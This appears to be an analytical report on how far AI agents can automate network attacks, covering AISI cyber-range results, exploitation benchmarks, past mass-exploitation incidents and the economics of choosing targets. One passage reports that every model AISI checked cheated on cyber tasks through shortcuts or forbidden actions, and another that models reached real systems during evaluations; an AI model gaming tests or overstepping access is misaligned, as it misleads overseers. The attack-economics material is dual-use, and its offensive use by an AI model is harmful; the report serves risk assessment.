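An exploit usually gets an attacker into one machine, but taking over a whole network requires many more steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built cyber ranges to test whether models can carry them out. One, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent begins with access to the network but no credentials, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It has to find vulnerable machines, steal credentials and use them to reach other parts of the network.

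In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once it had access to the network.

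That closely matches the organisations described in Google's old autonomy level. It does not quite show that Mythos Preview would have reached that level, because full automation would include getting into the network. AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Its test range had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

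AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reported that this version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported 2 of 10, but a difference of one success means little with so few attempts.

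The number of steps a model completes on these ranges depends heavily on how much computing power the tester pays for. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each multiplication of the computing budget brought a similar gain, with no sign of a limit. An attacker with many possible victims might prefer to spend little on each and give up early, so a range result at the largest budget may not be the best guide to mass exploitation.

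The open-weight results may be a better guide, because anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A run of the maximum length cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Safeguards had little effect on the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused shorter tasks, and AISI tried again.

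AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both Astra models had solved the range in every run they completed and that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

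| Model | Range | Runs in which it completed the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
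| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user could not expect the same performance. A mistake in the setup also gave the model a head start. Zero Energy is harder to attack than a soft target, but no security team was monitoring it, as one would a fully hardened target. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) nevertheless warned that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

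Shorter tests are becoming too easy to measure the limits of the most capable models. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend and succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so AISI could no longer measure their limits properly.

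Models may have cheated to get some of their recorded successes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat* describes an AISI check of cyber tasks in which all five models tested used shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions. They did so in between 7.8% of runs (Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). Cheating at these rates is enough to distort a close comparison between two models, but not to explain the progress since 2024.

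### Four abilities behind one success rate

Exploiting known vulnerabilities across thousands of organisations would take at least four abilities, and researchers have tested some of them much more than others. A headline result such as "87% of vulnerabilities" or "12 of 12 runs" does not by itself show that a model could attack on that scale.

Researchers have tested agents far more on exploiting a described flaw on a prepared target than on any other task. Fang and colleagues, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CVE-Bench (when it supplied descriptions) all measured this. In each case, the researchers had already made sure that the vulnerable software was running and that the agent could reach it. The best models now exploit described flaws very well under these conditions, even in software as hardened as a browser.

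Finding vulnerable systems is a separate task from exploiting them, and these benchmarks mostly don't test it. CVE-Bench gives the agent the address of an application, and AISI's two original ranges begin after the attacker has got in. Even CVE-Bench's harder setting, which leaves out the vulnerability descriptions, only requires the agent to find some flaw in a given system, whereas a mass exploiter has to find the systems that have a given flaw. Ordinary scanning can find candidates without AI, but working out which are exploitable is harder, and the FortiGate attacker often failed at it.

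One exception is the test in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen. The test covered a whole attack on a real network, including reconnaissance and the initial break-in, and Booz Allen reported that a leading model could carry out all of it independently. Because the attack was on a single network, the result doesn't show whether the model could pick vulnerable networks out of millions.

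Some accidental evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The evaluations weren't designed to measure how well models find poorly secured systems, so they give no success rate. But they show that a model can get into a real system that nobody set up for the test, often using simple methods.

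AISI's ranges test whether AI agents can act inside a network, and there is now strong evidence that they can. The ranges have no defenders, which is a serious gap for judging whether a model could take over a bank. This gap matters much less for a small firm with nobody watching its network, and a mass exploiter would mostly find victims of this kind.

Almost no tests have measured whether AI agents can repeat an attack across thousands of different systems. Benchmarks usually count a flaw as exploited if any of several attempts works, and each attempt starts from a clean copy of the target. In a real campaign, a failed attempt might crash the system or alert its owner, so the success rate of a single attempt is more informative. GPT-4's rate in 2024 was 40%, less than half the headline figure. That 40% is an average over 15 different flaws, so it does not measure how often an exploit for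 one flaw would work on different companies' servers.

An attacker doesn't need AI to exploit many nearly identical systems. They can write the exploit once and run it everywhere with a script, as people did with phf in the 1990s. A model would add most where the systems differ, because it could adjust the exploit to an unusual setup or decide what to steal after getting in. *CyberEvolver* provides a little evidence that adapting to different targets is difficult. Agents that shared one set of written lessons across targets solved only 12.5% to 20% of CVE-Bench without vulnerability descriptions. The best reported result for the same method with separate lessons for each target was 27.5%, although those agents also had more attempts. *CyberEvolver* did not test whether improvements made against one target would help with another, because existing benchmarks do not group similar flaws finely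 enough.

AISI has said it will track how well AI-enabled penetration testing campaigns, in which organisations have their own defences attacked, perform on real-world systems. If those campaigns cover enough organisations, they could provide the first good measurements of how much a model's success rate varies between real networks.

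## What past mass exploitation caused

The two most expensive known cases of mass exploitation are WannaCry and NotPetya, self-spreading programs from 2017 that did an estimated $4 billion and $10 billion of damage. Vulnerabilities in Log4j in 2021 and PHP in 2026 looked at least as dangerous when they became public but led to far fewer known break-ins than many experts had feared, so the number of systems with a flaw was a poor guide to the damage.

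### Exposed, compromised and harmed

A system is exposed if it has the vulnerability and an attacker can reach it. It is compromised once an attacker gets in, for example by running a command on it or reading its database. Harm is what people lose as a result, such as money, private data, working time or, in a hospital, treatment.

Scanning companies can count exposed systems from outside within hours. Compromises come to light much more slowly, through investigators, ransom demands and the breach notices that many laws require. Some are never discovered. Estimates of harm come last and are the least reliable. Early news about a new flaw therefore tends to give the number of exposed systems or attempted attacks. The number of attempts indicates how active attackers are, but failed attempts do no direct damage.

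These numbers often shrink at each step, because attackers fail against most exposed systems and ignore many of those they get into. But they can also grow, because one compromised server may hold the data of hundreds of organisations, and an organisation can lose a lot of money on a flaw that nobody used against it.

### MOVEit

MOVEit Transfer is a program from Progress Software that organisations use to exchange large or sensitive files, such as payrolls and medical records. Its web interface passed some of what visitors typed to its database without checking it properly, so a visitor could insert database commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the oldest kinds of web flaw. In May 2023, the extortion group Cl0p used the flaw to plant a web shell, a small program that runs commands sent over the web, on MOVEit servers around the world. The group then copied the files stored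 there.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, dated the first thefts to 27 May, the start of a holiday weekend in the United States. Progress published the flaw and a patch on 31 May. The flaw was a zero-day for those four days, so installing every available update gave customers no protection against it, and the victims included well-run organisations. The investigation firm Kroll later found signs in old logs that Cl0p had been testing ways into MOVEit since July 2021, so the group apparently held the method back until it could use it on everyone at once.

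The security firm Rapid7 counted roughly 2,500 MOVEit servers open to the internet when the patch came out. The anti-malware company Emsisoft, whose tally of victims was the most widely quoted, eventually counted 2,773 organisations and 95.8 million people. There were more victims than exposed servers because many of the organisations had never used MOVEit themselves but had data on a supplier's server. Zellis, a British payroll company, held staff records for the BBC, British Airways and the pharmacy chain Boots. The National Student Clearinghouse, which handles student records in the United States, reported that the theft affected about 890 colleges and universities. Maximus, a contractor for US government health programmes, estimated that it had lost the data of 8 to 11 million people.

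Emsisoft compiled its tally from breach notices, company filings and Cl0p's website. Some people appear in it more than once, since several organisations may have lost data about the same person. On the other hand, many of the organisations never said how many people's data they had lost. The tally is a rough but decent guide to the size of the theft.

Cl0p threatened to publish the files of victims who did not pay. It encrypted nothing, and most of the victims' own systems kept running. Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said in June 2023 that the group seemed to take only what was on the file-transfer server at the time and did not use the server to get further into victims' networks.

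Estimates of the cost differ enormously. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists, expected Cl0p to earn $75 million to $100 million, mostly from a few victims who paid very large sums. That figure covers only the attackers' income, not what victims spent on lawyers, investigators and notification letters. Emsisoft estimated $15.8 billion by multiplying its count of 95.8 million affected people by $165, the average cost of a stolen record in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2023.

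That multiplication is unreliable because IBM's average comes from breaches of roughly 2,000 to 100,000 records, and IBM warned readers against applying it to breaches of millions. Much of the cost of a breach does not depend on how many records are lost. Investigating a server, for example, costs about as much whether it held ten thousand names or ten million. IBM separately estimated the cost of a breach of 50 to 60 million records at $332 million, or about $6 per record. At that rate, MOVEit would have cost less than $600 million.

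Neither rate fits MOVEit, because it involved thousands of breaches of very different sizes, many arising from the same stolen file. IBM also measured only what breaches cost organisations, so neither total includes fraud against the people whose data Cl0p took. The cost could plausibly be anywhere from several hundred million dollars to several billion. The $15.8 billion figure is not a measured loss, so it doesn't justify ranking MOVEit above NotPetya.

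### Log4j

Log4j is a free component that Java software uses to log what it does. In 2021 it was in so many products that CISA officials expected a flaw in it to affect hundreds of millions of devices. The flaw was that Log4j treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. Anyone who could get a vulnerable server to log such text could make it download and run a program of their choice. In the game Minecraft, typing the text into the chat window was enough.

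An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j, released a fix within a day. The network company Cloudflare found traces of an attack from 1 December but saw no mass exploitation until after the announcement. Within days of the announcement, the security firm Check Point had seen exploitation attempts on more than 40% of the corporate networks it monitored.

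The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, chose Log4j for its first investigation. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (July 2022), the Board found that exploitation had generally been lower than many experts predicted for such a severe flaw. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had exploited Log4j.

Sophos, a British security company, had offered two explanations in January 2022. One was that the flaw was so alarming that defenders everywhere dropped other work to deal with it. The other was that attackers had to adapt the attack to each application that contained Log4j. The flaw was trivial to trigger, but a program that took over one product usually failed on others. Attackers had the most success against VMware Horizon, a remote-desktop product, because thousands of organisations ran it in much the same form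 and one working attack could be reused against all of them.

The second explanation seems stronger for the first weeks. Many owners could not patch quickly because they did not know which of their products contained Log4j. If the attack had worked unchanged on every product, attackers would have had plenty of time to use it. Over the following months, though, the response probably prevented a great many break-ins.

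The Board was cautious about its finding because nobody had collected the data to test it. Security companies could supply anecdotes, but there was no authoritative source on exploitation across countries and industries. Many organisations did not record whether an intruder had used Log4j, and reporting was mostly voluntary. In November 2022, four months after the Board's report, CISA and the FBI disclosed that hackers backed by the Iranian government had broken into a US federal agency through an unpatched Horizon server. They had entered in February, two months after the fix came out, installed a program to mine cryptocurrency and stolen passwords. The agency did not notice them for months, and many small companies presumably had undetected intruders too.

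There is no good estimate of the total loss. A large part of it must be the cost of defence, which fell on everyone who used the software, attacked or not. One US cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about a year's work for 16 people. The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

### WannaCry, NotPetya and SharePoint

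WannaCry and NotPetya were worms, programs that copy themselves between computers without anyone directing them. Both used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Microsoft had patched the flaw on 14 March, a month before the leak.

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017, two months after the patch. It encrypted the files on each computer and demanded $300 or more to restore them. Within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It might have spread much further, but Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm checked for a certain web address before it ran. He registered the address, which made most copies of the worm shut down.

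The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated that WannaCry caused up to $4 billion in losses worldwide. The attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as North Korean, collected only about $140,000 in ransoms. The worm disrupted about 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017). More than half of those trusts had no infected devices but had shut systems down as a precaution or depended on an infected organisation. The Department of Health later estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million.

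NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. Russian military hackers inserted it into an update of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most companies in Ukraine used to file taxes. Even fully patched computers were infected if they installed that update. Once inside a network, NotPetya used EternalBlue on machines that lacked Microsoft's patch. It also searched each computer's memory for passwords and used them to log in to other machines, including fully patched ones. One unpatched computer on which an administrator had logged in could be enough for NotPetya to infect the entire network.

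NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had built no working way to restore the files. The *Wired* article *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk ran M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Odesa office and had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The article gives a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The losses it lists for six large companies total about $2.3 billion, which is still a lot for a worm aimed mainly at one country. The public cannot check the remaining losses, which make up most of the estimate.

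In terms of patching, the 2025 SharePoint attacks fall between MOVEit and the worms. On 8 July 2025, Microsoft fixed two flaws in SharePoint, which organisations run on their own servers to share documents. Attackers found a way around the fixes, and by 18 July they were breaking into servers that had every available update. Microsoft released complete patches over the next few days. The Dutch firm Eye Security scanned more than 23,000 SharePoint servers and found more than 400 compromised, or under 2%. The intruders copied secret keys that let them return after the owner had patched the server. Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups based in China, two of them working for the state. The third installed ransomware on some victims' networks.

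### PHP2Shell

When the PHP project published its patches on 21 October 2026, many defenders expected attackers to use AI to turn them into working exploits within hours. Stanciuc (2026), in *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws*, quoted a researcher who feared instant, large-scale exploitation. To avoid that risk, some banks, airlines, railways and government agencies from Japan to Finland shut down online services while they patched, according to Evertiq's *Websites taken offline worldwide as operators rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026).

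The attempts came as quickly as anyone had predicted. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Cloudflare recorded thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the next day. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said they had not seen one succeed. The vice-president of the German agency BSI said planners had expected attackers to be much faster.

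Most of the attempts failed because the exploits were bad. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, spoke to dozens of experts, who said that most public exploits worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. Real servers usually have address space layout randomisation, which puts a program's data at unpredictable places in memory, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address tends to crash the program instead of taking it over. The security firm VulnCheck found a way around this protection with considerable effort, but knew of no other public or commercial exploit that had done so.

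Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry nine years earlier, told Greig that companies meant two different things by "exploitation". Some meant careful attacks by skilled groups, probably working for states. Others counted mass attempts with exploits that did not work. In the first week, this confusion led Sophos to withdraw a report of a successful attack and Palo Alto Networks to retract a statement linking PHP2Shell to a break-in at a European government agency.

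Firm evidence of success came on 26 October, with a report that attackers had run their own code on honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do to them, set up by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, described it as the first confirmed case. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports 35 successes and says Karimi had chosen settings to make the attack easier. By the morning of 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. The security firm watchTowr thought that reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was still not happening.

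One campaign is documented well enough to follow from exposure to harm. The Israeli security company Dream recovered the files of an attacker, probably Chinese and with AI tools installed, who used PHP2Shell against one maker's firewalls. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describe the steps:

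| Step | Firewalls left |
| --- | --- |
| A search engine for internet devices finds firewalls with an exposed management page | About 19,000 |
| The attacker's scanner gets an answer that gives the software version | About 5,000 |
| The attacker keeps four countries and the versions that the exploit fits | 240 |
| The exploit works, and the attacker installs a web shell | 24 |
| The attacker continues into the network behind the firewall | 2 |

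The Hacker News counts 25 compromised servers, three of them in the government-affiliated environment. The attacker compromised a tenth of the chosen targets and about one in 800 of the exposed firewalls. PHP2Shell alone did not give full control, so the attacker combined it with a known Linux flaw. The exploit was private and written for this firewall. Experts had said that most attacks with PHP2Shell would need such tailoring, as with Log4j.

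The first four steps were mass exploitation. The attacker saw which firewalls had been compromised and only then picked out two that belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream believes that the intruder obtained a full list of the organisation's users and probably still had access. The owners of the other 22 firewalls had suffered no known harm beyond a backdoor that the attacker could use or sell later. A count of compromised systems would not show this difference in harm.

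By 29 October, the monitoring firm GreyNoise had recorded at least six successful uses of PHP2Shell. These figures exclude undetected attacks. Dream learned of the firewall campaign by recovering the attacker's files, and an intruder with a private exploit has good reason to avoid servers that might be honeypots.

Whittaker credited the outcome partly to the secret preparations, in which the largest web hosts got the patches before the public did, and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Early patching can't have been the whole reason. On 22 October, Censys counted more than 41 million internet-facing services on affected versions and only about 1 million on fixed ones. Some of the 41 million may have been patched, since hosts sometimes fix a flaw without changing the version number, but tens of millions were probably still unpatched while attacks were failing. Censys'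 count is also over nine times Modat's total for all PHP services two days earlier, so the two companies evidently count different things. Neither figure shows how many servers had the settings an exploit needed.

Skilled people did build better exploits. A team at the startup Tolmo told reporters it had made one in less than a day, and the head of the security firm Trail of Bits said another worked on normally configured servers. Neither firm was attacking anyone. Hutchins noted that attackers had already scanned the internet for vulnerable servers, so they would have target lists ready if an exploit that good became public.

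Opinion was still divided six weeks after the patches. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had brought a real emergency or whether the industry had overreacted to PHP2Shell and other flaws found by AI. The shutdowns look excessive compared with the known break-ins, but on 21 October nobody knew how long a reliable exploit would take to develop, and an attacker had been trying to exploit the flaw since 17 October. There appears to be no public estimate of the cost of either the attacks or the shutdowns, and the shutdowns may well have cost more.

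On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another PHP flaw that could let an attacker run code, this time by interrupting PHP while it was overwriting stored session data.

WP2Shell, another flaw from 2026, suggests that the difficulty of the exploit mattered a good deal. It was a pair of vulnerabilities in WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, that gave an anonymous attacker complete control of a default installation. CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week* (2026) reports confirmed attacks within three days of the patch on 17 July. WordPress had sent automatic updates to many sites, yet millions remained vulnerable, according to Searchlight, the company whose researcher found the flaw. The first confirmed success with PHP2Shell took only two days longer, but it was against a decoy with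 easy settings.

### What made the worst cases severe

| Episode | Was a fix available when attacks began? | Exposed | Compromised | What the attackers did | Best available estimate of loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WannaCry (2017) | Yes, for two months | Unknown | Over 200,000 computers | Encrypted files for ransom | Up to $4 billion (Cyence) |
| NotPetya (2017) | Yes for the Windows flaw, but patched machines fell too | Users of M.E.Doc and the networks connected to them | No reliable total | Destroyed data | Over $10 billion (White House) |
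| Log4j (2021) | Not for the first attempts, but before mass exploitation | Perhaps hundreds of millions of devices | Unknown, fewer than many experts predicted | Mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords | None |
| MOVEit (2023) | No | About 2,500 servers | 2,773 organisations affected, many through suppliers | Stole files and threatened to publish them | Disputed, from under $1 billion to $15.8 billion |
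| SharePoint (2025) | Only an incomplete one | Part of the 23,000 servers scanned | Over 400 servers | Stole keys, installed some ransomware | None |
| PHP2Shell (2026) | Not for the first attempts, then yes for supported versions | Over 41 million services on affected versions | 24 or 25 firewalls and a few other known cases | Installed web shells, entered at least one network | None |

Whether a patch existed explains little of the difference in losses. The two most expensive episodes began months after Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw, while a zero-day in SharePoint led to a few hundred known compromises. The number of exposed servers explains even less, since MOVEit had by far the fewest and its exploitation affected tens of millions of people.

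Both of the worst cases involved self-spreading code. A worm spreads without an attacker choosing each victim. From an infected machine, it can reach other computers on the same network that a firewall hides from internet scans. This is how an infection on one computer in Odesa could disable Maersk's systems worldwide. In the PHP2Shell campaign, by contrast, the attacker had to filter the targets, adapt the exploit to each version and then continue manually in the two cases that looked valuable.

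Destructive intent raised the loss per infected computer. WannaCry and NotPetya shared an exploit and appeared six weeks apart, but WannaCry's makers wanted ransoms, while NotPetya's wanted to do damage. NotPetya also had better ways to spread inside a network, so intent can't explain the entire gap between WannaCry's $4 billion in losses and NotPetya's $10 billion. Still, thieves generally have reason to leave a victim's systems running, as Cl0p did in 2023. An intruder who wants to read a government's files will also try hard not to break anything.

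Shared suppliers also widened the harm. NotPetya's makers got into much of Ukraine's economy through one company's update server for the M.E.Doc software. Cl0p didn't need a worm to reach the data of many organisations, because Zellis and the National Student Clearinghouse each held it in one place. An attacker doesn't have to know in advance which targets are shared suppliers. Cl0p went after every MOVEit server it could find, and some happened to belong to companies that served hundreds of others.

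Log4j and PHP2Shell could have caused all of this. A worm could in principle have spread through either flaw, and the exposed systems must have included servers at major suppliers. But at least at first, attackers lacked a single exploit that worked reliably on many different systems. Losses from the two episodes were also modest because of who got in and what they wanted. The firewall attacker had full control of 24 devices and left 22 of them alone. Someone who wanted to wipe the devices could have done so with the same access and very little extra skill.

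## How automation changes which targets are worth attacking

Criminals leave most weakly defended systems alone because breaking into them would cost more than it earned. AI lowers the cost of each attempt, which makes smaller and more unusual victims worth attacking, and it may help attackers reach vulnerable systems before their owners patch them. Making money from a break-in is still hard, and cheaper break-ins could make it harder, because more criminals would compete for the same victims.

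### The break-even point

An attacker who wants money has reason to try a target if

p × g > c

An attack is worth attempting when pg > c, where p is the chance that it succeeds, g is what the attacker gains from a success, and c is the cost of the attempt, including the attacker's time. The gain must therefore exceed c/p. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each costs $500, the attacker loses money on average by attacking targets worth less than $5,000. If the cost falls to $5 and the success rate stays the same, any target worth more than $50 becomes profitable.

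The number of extra targets depends on how many organisations there are of each size. If ten times as many organisations qualify each time the minimum gain that justifies an attack falls tenfold, the fall from $5,000 to $50 would multiply the number of worthwhile targets by a hundred. The tenfold increase is only an assumption, but small organisations do greatly outnumber large ones.

Computing is already cheap enough to affect which targets are worth attacking. A full-length GLM-5.2 run on AISI's simulated company network cost about $46. At that price, an attacker with a one-in-ten chance of success and no other costs would break even on organisations worth $460 to them.

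Some costs come before the first attempt. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. If F is that one-off cost, an attacker who tries N targets can expect to make

N × (p × g − c) − F

If each attempt earns $5 on average after its own costs, an exploit that costs $10,000 to develop is profitable only with more than 2,000 targets, while one that costs $100 needs just over 20. For a well-known n-day in popular software, someone has often already published an exploit, so the development cost is small and the cost per attempt matters more. For software that few people use, the development cost may be the main thing keeping attackers away.

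### Why most weak targets escape

In 2011, about two billion people used the internet. Most of them ignored most security advice, yet fewer than 5% a year had an account hijacked. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) offers an explanation. The saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link holds when one determined attacker targets one victim. An attacker who targets many people has to pay for every attempt but earns only from the ones that succeed. The attack can lose money overall even if some of the targets would be very profitable, because the attacker can't tell in advance which ones they are.

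Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of them, and it can find the bank username for 1% of those. An attacker would get into one account for every million people tried. If a hundred attackers try this, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. If each account holds $100, each attacker can expect only a ten-thousandth of a cent per person tried.

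Careful users therefore protect careless ones by lowering the average return until the attack is not worth running. The paper covers only consumers and attackers who want money, but the reasoning extends to small organisations. A dental practice with an unpatched server may escape attack for years because finding and exploiting such practices costs attackers more on average than it earns them.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) shows how hard it is for attackers to identify profitable targets. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even, the attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. Few tests are that good. A positive mammogram, for example, is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than those without it.

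Profitable targets are much easier to choose when attempts are cheap. If the cost per attempt falls a hundredfold, the attacker can break even with one success in 2,000 attempts, so a sign that is five times more common among profitable targets than among others is enough. An attacker could then make money with quite crude selection methods, such as checking the software version.

Criminals have long been able to make attempts cheaply when an attack works the same way everywhere. Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets, as with spam or a worm. Most types of attack are not scalable, because they need separate work on each victim. Some defences work by making an attack less scalable, such as address space layout randomisation, which defeated most of the public PHP2Shell exploits.

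Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argued that an attacker who puts effort into each victim reaches so few that they have to choose victims worth much more than average. A mass attacker has to keep the effort per person close to zero. Roitzsch (2010), in *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, a set of slides on that paper, gives an example in which personalising a mass attack might raise its yield by a factor of 4.5. Personalising would be profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost per person, which rules out any human work.

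### What language models make cheaper

Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could free attackers from having to choose between reaching many victims and putting effort into each. A model can read what it finds on a system and adapt, which used to require a person.

Automation would lead to more attacks on rarely used software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is usually cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have preferred popular programs even though these are better defended. If a model can find simple flaws in obscure programs for a few dollars, having few users no longer protects a program much.

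Automation would also increase the gain from each victim. Most ransomware treats every victim the same way, but a model could read each victim's messages and look for whatever that victim would pay most to keep private. Carlini and colleagues tested part of this on half a million emails from employees of Enron, a collapsed energy company. A standard scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its reports were wrong. A language model found over 600, and fewer than 5% of its reports were wrong. Without human help, a model also found material suitable for blackmail, such as an executive's affair with another employee.

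Searching the whole collection cost $1.50 with the scanning tool and roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest models. The researchers calculated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents. The cheapest models cost $0.00012 to $0.0002 per email, six to ten times the extra amount an attacker could spend on each person in Roitzsch's example. So in 2025 a model was still too expensive for personalising mass spam on those terms, but cheap enough for searching the files of a company the attacker had already broken into. Prices have been falling quickly. GPT-4o mini was more precise than the original GPT-4 at about a hundredth of the price.

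Unreliable models are also less of a problem for criminals than for most businesses. If 10% of the flaws a model reports do not exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. Carlini and colleagues thought in 2025 that models were not yet good enough to help the most skilled attackers much. Their economic argument does not depend on that judgement, which tests on browsers and simulated networks have since made out of date.

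Skilled attackers are rare and their time is limited. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, calls this "attacker scarcity" in *Offense at Scale* and gives the example of a software company with 50 employees. Expert attackers leave it alone because they have more valuable targets, and its defences may contribute little. In the break-even formula, the cost of an attempt, c, therefore includes what the attacker could have earned elsewhere. Someone who can make $10,000 a day from large firms will not spend a day on a firm worth $1,000, even if the attack is certain to work. AI agents weaken this protection because an attacker can run many copies at once, and so can attack the small firm without delaying an attack on a large one.

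Irregular adds that a model can have this effect without carrying out the whole attack. If it speeds up the steps that used to need an expert, a person can direct the rest and still reach many more victims.

Defenders can use AI too, and if they do, p, the chance that an attack succeeds, should fall. Halving p doubles the smallest gain worth pursuing. But to cancel out a hundredfold fall in cost, defenders would have to make success a hundred times less likely. A single organisation could do this by fixing its passwords and closing an exposed login page. It is much less plausible across all soft targets, since they are soft largely because nobody is looking after them.

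### The race with patching

Speed also affects how many targets an attacker has. Suppose that owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every h days. The share still open t days after the patch is

2^(−t/h)

With h = 30, an attacker who starts on day 20 finds 63% of the systems still open. One who starts on day 1 finds 98%, so speed alone enlarges the pool by about half. The benefit depends on how quickly owners patch:

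| Time for owners to fix half | Open on day 1 | Open on day 20 | Increase in the pool from starting on day 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 days | 95% | 40% | About 140% |
| 30 days | 98% | 63% | About 55% |
| 60 days | 99% | 79% | About 25% |

A faster exploit helps most against owners who patch promptly, because owners who take months to patch are exposed to slow attackers anyway. The benefit of speed is also limited, since an attacker who starts before the patch comes out finds 100% of the systems vulnerable, barely more than on day 1.

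Attackers may already be close to that limit. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report (Kutscher, 2026), estimates that exploitation in 2025 began an average of seven days before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier averages as 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024. A few zero-days that attackers used in secret for months could pull these means down a long way, so the means don't show that attackers exploit a typical n-day before its patch.

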